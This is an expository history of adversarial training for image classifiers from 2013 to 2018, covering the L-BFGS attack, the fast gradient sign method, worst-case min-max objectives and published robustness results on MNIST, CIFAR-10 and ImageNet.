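# Adversarial training from 2013 to 2018: from added adversarial examples to worst-case optimization

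## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and what an adversary is allowed to do

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. It alters ordinary inputs slightly to push the classifier towards a wrong answer, then trains the classifier on them with their correct labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought the idea into deep learning in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep neural network give an image a label the researchers chose. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for such images and tried feeding them back into training. By 2018 an influential line of work instead described adversarial training as an optimization problem, in which training minimizes the worst loss an adversary can cause within a stated set of changes. Most of the work in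 between concerned image classifiers, as Yuan, He and colleagues noted in their survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

### Classifiers, loss and two gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one of k labels. A grey image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three. A neural network computes this function as a chain of simpler functions, called layers, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. The last layer gives each label a probability, and the network returns the label with the highest probability.

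A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the network's answer is when the correct label is y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The goal of training is to find parameters that make the average loss small over all the images the classifier might meet. Statisticians call this average the risk. Nobody can compute it, so in practice one minimizes the average over a training set, which is called empirical risk minimization. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this method tremendously successful on ordinary images but say that it often fails to produce models that withstand altered ones.

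The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, ∇θL, has one entry per parameter, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that parameter. At each training step, the algorithm keeps the images fixed and moves θ a little way against this gradient to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same method to differentiate the loss with respect to the image while holding θ fixed. The result, ∇xL, has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether a small increase or decrease in that value would raise the loss.

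A two-pixel image shows how the gradient used in training differs from the one used in an attack. Suppose a classifier computes twice the first pixel minus the second, answers A when the result is positive and B when it is negative, and converts the result into a probability of A with the logistic function. The image (0.5, 0.5), whose correct label is A, gives 0.5, so the probability of A is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The gradient of the loss with respect to the two weights is about (−0.19, −0.19), so a training step raises both weights to reduce the loss. The gradient with respect to the two pixels is about (−0.76, 0.38), so an attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second to increase the loss.

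### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Random changes do far less harm. Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits so that a small network misclassified all of them, with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

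In practice, the term is used a little more loosely than the definition. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls any output of an attack procedure an "adversarial image", whether or not the model misclassifies it. Adversarial training in practice uses all of these outputs.

Researchers make "slightly" precise by setting a perturbation budget, ε, and requiring that the difference between the altered image and the original have a norm of at most ε. A norm is a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The set of inputs within ε of the original is called a ball around it, although it is round only in ℓ2.

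For the same image (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.2, the ℓ∞ ball is a square that runs from 0.3 to 0.7 in each pixel, and the ℓ2 ball is the disc of radius 0.2 that just fits inside it. The most damaging point in the square is the corner (0.3, 0.7), where the classifier computes −0.1 and outputs B, so an adversarial example exists. That corner is 0.28 from the centre, which puts it outside the disc. The most damaging point in the disc is roughly (0.32, 0.59), where the classifier computes 0.05 and still outputs A. At this image and this ε, the classifier is therefore robust under the ℓ2 norm but not under the ℓ∞ norm.

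The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of radius ε differ more as the number of pixels d grows, because a corner of the ℓ∞ ball lies at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its centre. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that distance is 28ε. A budget is therefore meaningless unless its norm is specified. Whether either norm matches what people see as a small change is disputed.

Researchers define the attacker's task in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, while Mądry and colleagues fixed ε and looked for the highest loss inside the ball. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. A minimal change shows how sensitive the classifier is, but an attacker allowed a larger change would use it to aim for a confident mistake, which a small shift in the decision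 threshold will not undo. Attacks can also be targeted, aiming at one particular wrong label, or untargeted, accepting any wrong label.

### Three datasets and two scales for ε

Nearly every result in this literature comes from one of three image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in greyscale, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has small colour images, also in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million photographs in more than 21,000 categories, but the adversarial training experiments use the subset made for an annual recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) counts 1,431,167 annotated images and 1,000 classes in the contest's 2012 edition. *Deep Convolutional Neural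 Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives the image size as 256 × 256 pixels. Because so many ImageNet classes resemble one another, researchers often report two accuracies for it: top-1, the share of images for which the network's first prediction is correct, and top-5, the share for which the correct label is among its first five predictions.

ImageNet is so large that most attack studies use only part of it, as Yuan and colleagues observe. As late as 2016, Kurakin and colleagues wrote that all earlier work on defences had used only small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

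Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many experiments divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. Researchers report ε on either scale, sometimes without saying which, so readers have to convert. The table gives three ℓ∞ budgets. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets come from Mądry and colleagues, and the ImageNet budget is the top of the range that Kurakin and colleagues used in training.

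| Dataset | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | ε, scale 0 to 1 | ε, scale 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 0.031 | 8 |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256, colour | 196,608 | 1,000 | 0.063 | 16 |

The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget because of how the images differ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, so people can still read a digit after large changes to every pixel. The budget still has an upper limit. Mądry and colleagues note that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. The smallest step that an 8-bit image can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, and Goodfellow and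 colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than that.

Some early values of ε fit neither scale. Goodfellow and colleagues report an attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, but they had first preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so multiplying ε by 255 does not make it comparable with the 8 in the table.

### What the adversary knows

A threat model specifies what the adversary may change, by how much, and what it knows about the model. In the work on adversarial training, the adversary acts only at test time, so it may alter the images given to the trained model but not the training data or the model itself.

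In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute ∇xL directly. In a transfer attack, the adversary doesn't have the target's parameters, so it builds adversarial examples against another model, often one trained for the purpose, and applies them to the target. Transfer works because separately trained models tend to make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large fraction of the examples they made for one network also fooled networks with other architectures, and even networks trained on a different half of the training data.

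Many papers call transfer attacks "black-box" attacks, though that term also covers attacks that query the target and use its outputs. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that a black-box adversary knows nothing about the target. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels, and someone attacking an animal classifier can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals.

Attacks of this sort on simpler classifiers are older than the deep-learning literature. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalised for each change to a message. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) then considered an attacker who has to learn about the filter before evading it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used gradients to get malicious PDF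 files past support vector machines and neural networks. An attacker with a substitute model trained on only 100 files did almost as well as one with full knowledge.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an adversary attacks each image under a stated budget, and it depends heavily on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks with ε = 8 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Under white-box attacks at the same ε, its accuracy was 56.1% with one step, 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with twenty. Its accuracy was 64.2% on images made by running the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy of the network.

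Ideally, a robustness evaluation would measure accuracy against the worst perturbation in the ball. A real attack can miss that perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is either right or too high, and it can be hard to tell by how much. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study in which Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to the classifier's nonlinearity, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and they later showed that a gradient-based attack could evade nonlinear detectors too.

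Gradient-based attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is. In the experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much more robust than support vector machines, because the networks' output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary and the attack had no slope to follow. Adding a second term to the attack's objective, which drew the altered files towards legitimate ones, let the attack make progress on many of them.

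Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, since the classifier that is more accurate on clean images may be less accurate at larger ε.

### What are adversarial examples for?

Researchers in this period could share these definitions and still disagree about what adversarial examples contribute to training. Szegedy and colleagues thought of them as extra data. They compared their procedure to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice of finding the cases a model gets wrong and giving them more weight in further training. Goodfellow and colleagues presented adversarial training mainly as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training set, though they noted that it can also be seen as minimizing the worst-case error. Kurakin and colleagues recommended it for models that overfit and for cases where security is a concern.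 Mądry and colleagues treated the adversarial example as an approximate solution to an optimization problem, the search for the highest loss in the ball, and considered training successful when even that loss is small.

Much of the debate between 2013 and 2018 depended on whether adversarial examples were seen as extra data, a regularizer or the solution of an optimization problem. The choice affects how strong the attack used in training must be. If the examples serve as a regularizer, the aim is to reduce error on clean test images, and a quick, crude attack may be enough for that. If they are supposed to be the worst case, a crude attack that falls short of it leaves the model untrained against the inputs that matter.

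## Adversarial examples as extra training data, 2013 to 2014

The idea of using adversarial examples as extra training data grew out of a common practice in computer vision, in which researchers add shifted, cropped or distorted copies of training images and keep the labels unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues considered this statistically inefficient, because the copies of one image are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training. They proposed making the process adaptive by searching near each training image for points that the current network gets wrong. Goodfellow (2018), one of the co-authors, said that his earliest written record of the work was an e-mail from 2012.

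### The smallest change that reaches a chosen label

The attack starts with an image x, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l that the attacker wants the classifier f to give. It looks for the change r that solves this problem:

minimize ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

This is hard to solve directly. The label either changes or it doesn't, so the condition f(x + r) = l gives an optimization algorithm no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

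minimize c‖r‖₂ + L(θ, x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss here is measured against the target label l, so lowering it makes the network more likely to classify the image as l. The constant c sets how heavily each unit of change to the image is penalized. For each c, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients and keeps each pixel within its range. They used a line search, solving the problem again for different values of c, to find the best one.

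The two-pixel classifier from the background section illustrates the search for c. It labels the image (0.5, 0.5) as A, and the nearest point labeled B is 0.22 away. With c = 1.2, the penalty on distance is too large, so the solution moves the image by only 0.16 and the label stays A. With c = 1, the solution reaches B but moves the image by 0.32, farther than necessary. With c = 1.1, it reaches B after moving 0.24. The smallest successful change therefore comes from the largest c at which the attack still works. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the minimum c, which does not fit their formula. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the search more clearly as solving the problem for many values of c and choosing the one that gives the closest adversarial example.

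The method would find the smallest possible change if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the attack may miss a smaller one. Even so, Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, label varied photographs as ostriches. Over 64 images, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

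### From hard negatives to manufactured ones

Hard-negative mining retrains a model with more weight on its own mistakes, but it is limited to existing images. It has no mistakes to use if a network already classifies its whole training set correctly, as did the small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST. One of them, called 100-100-10 for its two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, had a training error of 0% and a test error of 1.64%.

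The L-BFGS attack can find images that a network misclassifies very close to images it classifies correctly. Szegedy and colleagues thought of these mistakes as lying in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They also had reason to expect that training on these examples would help the network classify ordinary images, because the same examples often fooled networks with other architectures or other training data, and so could not simply be a result of one network overfitting.

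To test this, Szegedy and colleagues trained a 100-100-10 network on the original training set mixed with a pool of adversarial examples. They continually replaced a random part of the pool with newly generated examples to keep up with the changing network. The test error was below 1.2%. They report that a network of this size gets 1.6% with weight decay alone, which penalizes large weights, and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training. On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, that is fewer than 120 mistakes, against about 160 with weight decay and 130 with dropout. The gain over weight decay is substantial, but the gain over dropout is about ten digits, which could easily be chance. Szegedy and colleagues called their evidence preliminary.

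Szegedy and colleagues saw improvements only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer, a detail they called subtle but essential. The attack treats a layer's output as the input to the rest of the network and finds a small harmful change to it. They then trained all the layers above on the changed output, keeping a separate pool of examples for each layer and alternating between the pools. Examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input or the lower layers. The earliest gain from adversarial training therefore depended on altered internal activations that don't correspond to any particular image.

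The attack was also too slow for large experiments. In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard later timed it on a 2015 laptop at more than 4 seconds per MNIST digit for a small convolutional network, and more than 50 seconds per image for a larger network on CIFAR-10. At 4 seconds each, attacking the 60,000 MNIST training digits once would take almost three days, and the pool needs fresh examples throughout training. The fast gradient sign method took 20 milliseconds per digit in the same test, or 20 minutes for the training set.

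### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues got this speed by replacing the loss with a linear approximation. For a small change η to the image,

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + η · ∇xL(θ, x, y).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on η, so the attacker only has to maximize the second, which is the sum over all pixels of the change to a pixel times the gradient entry for that pixel. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each change can be anything from −ε to ε, whatever happens to the other pixels. Each product is therefore largest when the pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

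η = ε · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y)).

The approximate rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. The method needs one gradient and no search. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) point out in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* that it exactly solves the linearized problem. How well it works on the real network depends on how close to linear the loss is across the whole ball.

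Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the pixels through the logistic function, so the direction that raises the loss is the same at every point, and FGSM finds the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean test digits and 99% of FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear view to explain why adversarial examples exist. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of n inputs, called its activation, and the average absolute weight is m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction opposite to its weight's sign lowers the activation by εmn. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.25 the activation falls by 784 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 19.6, although each pixel contributes only 0.025 on average. If the activation was 5, the logistic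 function gives the first class a probability above 99%. The attack lowers the activation to −14.6 and the probability to almost zero.

Random changes of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the average shift is zero. The standard deviation is 0.7, which is 28 times smaller than the attacker's shift.

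Until then, researchers had speculated that deep networks were vulnerable because they were extremely nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear, since popular types of unit are designed to behave almost linearly to make training easier. As evidence, they cited the success of FGSM, a crude attack. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to several classes, misclassified 99.9% of test digits under FGSM. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

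Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the activation on the clean image usually grows with the number of pixels, as the attacker's shift does. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so their ratio stays the same. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%, and to fool either on 99% of the digits, the attacker needed about the same change per pixel, roughly 0.16. They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples, in which one half of each image was noise and the other half was entirely black or entirely white.

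The experiment with enlarged digits is a good objection to the idea that high dimension is enough to cause adversarial examples. But enlarging the digits adds no new information, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when extra inputs bring new, weakly informative features. The objection also doesn't apply to FGSM itself, which requires only that the loss be roughly linear over a distance of ε.

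### Training on clean and adversarial images together

FGSM was fast enough to run at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y)), y).

They used α = 0.5, their first guess, and tried no other value because it worked well enough. The attack uses the current parameters, so the adversarial examples change as the network does, much as the pool did in 2013.

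In logistic regression, the regularizing effect can be calculated exactly. The worst perturbation lowers the activation in favour of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With the weights in the example above, the drop is 19.6. A digit that the model classifies correctly with an activation of 25 still has 5.4 after the attack, and its loss is only about 0.005. A digit with an activation of 15 ends up at −4.6, with a loss of 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards larger margins or smaller weights, but this effect almost disappears for digits with a large enough margin.

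A closely related regularizer, ℓ1 weight decay, adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss however confident the model becomes. Goodfellow and colleagues found it much harder to use than adversarial training. Adversarial training of maxout networks worked well with ε = 0.25, but ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% training error. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but had no regularizing benefit.

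On clean MNIST digits, adversarial training lowered the error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged each layer from 240 to 1,600 units. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With it, they decided when to stop training based on the error on adversarial validation images, which kept falling after the error on clean ones had levelled off. Four of five runs gave 0.77% and one gave 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This was about a third lower than the error of the same-sized network without adversarial training, which is the fairest comparison. The average was the best reported for networks that receive no information about which pixels are neighbours, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

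The adversarially trained network also resisted FGSM much better. To check whether any perturbation of this size would have improved resistance as much, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two control networks on digits with random noise added. The table gives each network's error on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 and its average confidence in its wrong answers.

| Training of the maxout network | Error on FGSM examples | Confidence when wrong |
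|---|---|---|
| Clean digits only | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Each pixel moved by +ε or −ε at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Each pixel moved by a random amount between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Clean and FGSM digits | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Noise had almost no effect, as expected from the cancellation argument. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as "hard example mining among the set of noisy inputs", because it trains only on the noisy versions that are hard to classify. This was similar to the 2013 comparison with hard-negative mining. Another of their experiments suggests that extra examples have to be difficult in a relevant way to improve clean accuracy. They trained a maxout network to recognize images of pure Gaussian noise as belonging to no class. It learned to do so perfectly, but its error on the MNIST test set didn't fall significantly.

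Goodfellow and colleagues got results that disagreed with the 2013 finding about layers. They found that perturbing the image usually worked better than perturbing the hidden layers in networks whose hidden units have no upper limit, because training these networks with perturbed hidden layers makes their activations so large that the perturbation no longer matters. The 2013 network had used sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried units with bounded outputs, perturbing the image worked about as well as perturbing the hidden layers.

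### Do the gains on clean images hold up?

The case for using adversarial examples as training data depends on whether they improve clean accuracy, and the evidence from 2013 and 2014 is an improvement on only a few dozen handwritten digits. Nayebi and Ganguli later trained MNIST networks with the mixed objective, again with α = 0.5, as a baseline for their own defence. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.3% in a fully connected network with sigmoid units and from 98.1% to 92.3% in one with rectified linear units. In a convolutional network, it barely changed, from 99.35% to 99.32%. Accuracy on FGSM examples rose from under 6% to between 82% and 91% in all three networks. The improvement in robustness to FGSM is therefore much easier to reproduce than the improvement on clean digits.

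Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the effect on clean accuracy varies because adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which helps when a model overfits a small set of labelled examples but does harm when the model has trouble fitting its training set. This fits their ImageNet experiments, in which adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by slightly under one percentage point. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that adversarial training would make an underfitting model worse.

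Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) provided the best evidence for the data view in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, which used adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy on ImageNet. They noted that earlier gains from fully supervised training had come only on small datasets. They blamed this on batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal features by their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so a batch that mixes them gives misleading estimates for both. Their method, AdvProp, trains on the sum of the clean and adversarial losses, much as in 2014, but gives adversarial images their own normalization layers. The network uses these layers only during training and shares all its other parameters between the two kinds of image.

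AdvProp raised the top-1 accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then the most accurate model trained on ImageNet without extra data, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones, as would be expected if adversarial examples prevent overfitting. Xie and colleagues used much smaller perturbations than the MNIST experiments, at most 4 on the scale from 0 to 255. When they trained EfficientNet-B3 only on adversarial images, without mixing in clean ones, its accuracy on clean images was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training.

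Researchers still use adversarial examples as extra data, often where labelled data are scarce. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), researchers cut down a training set, trained a network on what was left, and then added at most one adversarial input for each clean one. Accuracy on clean test data rose in every run, by about one percentage point on average. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), adversarial training improved the classification of unaltered recordings for both network architectures tested, provided the researchers chose the perturbation budget well.

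### What the 2014 tests left open

Goodfellow and colleagues judged their network mainly by its error on clean digits and tested its robustness only with FGSM, the attack they had trained it on. In their transfer tests, FGSM examples built on the original network fooled the adversarially trained one on 19.6% of digits, and examples built on the adversarially trained network fooled the original on 40.9%. Kurakin and colleagues later found that the adversarially trained network could infer the correct label from the FGSM pattern for at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits, too few to explain the drop in error. The larger uncertainty was whether a stronger attack would find adversarial examples that FGSM missed.

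Gu and Rigazio were already testing defences more severely in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). They trained a network called an autoencoder to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals, and placed it in front of their classifiers. It removed at least 90% of the errors caused by the attack. They then ran an L-BFGS attack on the autoencoder and the classifier together. For their 100-100-10 network, the average change needed to fool the combination was 0.049, against 0.084 for the classifier alone, so the defence had made the system easier to attack. Next, they trained networks with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to changes in its input. This raised the average change for the 100-100-10 network to 0.107, but the attack still succeeded every time, and the error on clean digits rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues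 gave no comparable figures for their adversarially trained network, so their results do not show how small a change could fool it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that FGSM can change an image much more than is needed to fool a classifier. They compared it with their attack, DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves the image to the nearest decision boundary. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the smallest successful changes FGSM found were on average as large as the image, measured by Euclidean length. DeepFool's changes were a fifth as large, and those from L-BFGS were a quarter as large. Part of this gap arises because FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack that changes every pixel, which makes its changes large in Euclidean length. Even so, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that an imprecise attack could lead to wrong conclusions about how robust a classifier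 is.

In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues already wrote that their procedure could be seen as "minimizing the worst case error when the data is perturbed by an ...", and compared it to learning to play a game. They also noted that it minimizes an upper bound on the average loss under random noise, since the highest loss in the perturbation ball can't be lower than the average loss there. They did not write the worst case into their objective as an explicit maximum, though other researchers did so before 2017. For logistic regression, this makes no difference, because FGSM reaches the maximum. For a deep network, the loss at the FGSM point may be well below the maximum, and they didn't measure the difference.

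## Worst-case training objectives before 2017

By the end of 2015, several groups had written the worst case into the training objective as an explicit maximum:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + rᵢ, yᵢ) ].

For each training image xᵢ, the inner maximization finds the perturbation rᵢ within the budget that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization looks for parameters θ that make the sum of these losses small. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) both give this objective, and both came out in November 2015. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015), presented at a data-mining conference the same year, uses a version of it. All three groups considered the inner problem too hard to solve for a deep network and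 replaced it with a single gradient step.

### Linearizing the inner problem

Huang and colleagues regarded earlier forms of adversarial training as heuristics, because no analysis showed that a classifier trained on FGSM examples would be robust. They wanted robustness to follow from the training objective. If the highest loss in the ball is small, no perturbation in the ball can cause a high loss, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

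To approximate the highest loss, they treated the network as linear around the image, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, but solved the linear problem for three norms. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation is a step of length ε in the direction of g. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it is FGSM. An ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, so the best perturbation puts all of ε on the pixel where g has the largest absolute value. In each case, the estimated rise in loss is ε times the dual norm of g, meaning the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other.

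The two-pixel classifier from the background section gives the image (0.5, 0.5) a loss of 0.47. The table shows what happens to that image under each budget when ε = 0.2.

| Norm of the budget | Perturbed image | Loss by linear estimate | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ℓ2 | (0.32, 0.59) | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| ℓ1 | (0.30, 0.50) | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The estimates are slightly low because the loss curves upwards. The perturbed images are still the true worst cases, since the classifier inside the loss is linear.

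Huang and colleagues also designed an attack that uses the linear approximation to estimate, for each wrong label, the smallest change that would make the network score that label above the correct one. The attack then moves the image in the direction of the smallest of these changes. With ten labels, this takes ten times as much computation as one gradient of the loss, so they used the attack for testing and not for training.

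### The gradient of a maximum

The outer minimization needs the gradient of the highest loss with respect to the parameters. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss around one image. When θ changes, the loss at any fixed perturbed image changes, but the worst perturbation moves too, so one might expect the gradient to need a second term for that movement. Huang and colleagues proved that it doesn't. If r* is the worst perturbation at θ, then for almost every θ

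∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + r*, y).

The proof assumes a limit on how fast φ can change as θ changes. In practice, the result means one can find the worst perturbation, add it to the image, and then compute the ordinary training gradient as if the perturbed image were a fixed training example.

The movement of r* drops out of the derivative because r* already maximizes the loss, and a small shift away from a maximum barely changes the value. In the two-pixel example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, suppose training raises the first weight from 2 to 2.1. The loss falls by 0.01550 if the adversary keeps its old perturbation and by 0.01546 if it switches to the new worst one.

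This rule is a form of Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization that Mądry and colleagues later used for the same purpose. The theorem requires the set of allowed perturbations to be closed and bounded, as a norm ball is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to θ to vary continuously. Deep networks break the second condition because rectified linear units and max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values, create kinks in the loss where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that these kinks have measure zero, so training should never land on one in practice.

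The theorem also concerns the global maximum, but an attack on a deep network finds a local maximum at best. Mądry and colleagues address this by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which that local maximum is the global one. A training step then reduces the loss for an adversary confined to that region, but the loss may be higher elsewhere in the ball.

Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers φ, but their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises φ. The two claims are not equivalent when several perturbations share the highest loss. Suppose two perturbations tie and their gradients with respect to two parameters are (−2, 1) and (1, 1). A step against the first gradient, in the direction (2, −1), lowers the loss at the first perturbation but raises it at the second, so the worst-case loss rises. The 2015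 version avoids this error because its formula applies only where φ has a gradient, and φ has none at such a tie.

For the 2015 methods, these refinements mattered less than the choice of the perturbation r. A single linearized step may not reach even a local maximum of the loss. Training on the resulting point lowers the loss there but guarantees nothing about the rest of the ball.

### Tests of the "strong adversary"

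Huang and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with perturbations of ℓ2 length 1.5. A perturbation of that length spread equally over all 784 pixels changes each by 0.054, about a fifth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed. Huang and colleagues trained only on images perturbed with the ℓ2 step. The table gives the accuracy of networks with two hidden layers, each attacked with its own gradients.

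| Training method | Hidden units | Clean | FGSM direction | ℓ2 gradient step | Smallest change over labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100, 100 | 97.7% | 28.7% | 20.1% | 7.4% |
| Dropout | 200, 200 | 98.2% | 44.0% | 32.1% | 19.3% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues' method | 500, 500 | 99.1% | 93.9% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 500, 500 | 99.0% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 86.2% |

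The rise from 7.4% to 86.2% overstates the effect of the training method, because the ordinary network was also much smaller. The two adversarially trained networks were the same size and differed by 2.6 points under the most effective attack. The test also favoured the newer method, because it used perturbations in the norm that method had trained on.

The gap was wider for LeNet, an early convolutional network. Under the same attack, its accuracy was 50.1% after ordinary training, 90.4% with Goodfellow and colleagues' method and 96.3% with Huang and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.5, the three figures were 41.0%, 73.4% and 75.0%. When Huang and colleagues added batch normalization to the CIFAR-10 network, ordinary training alone gave 73.8%, and their own method gave 75.9%. All the attacks in these experiments took a single gradient step. Batch normalization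 probably changed the shape of the loss so that one step was worse at finding adversarial examples, and is unlikely to have removed most of them.

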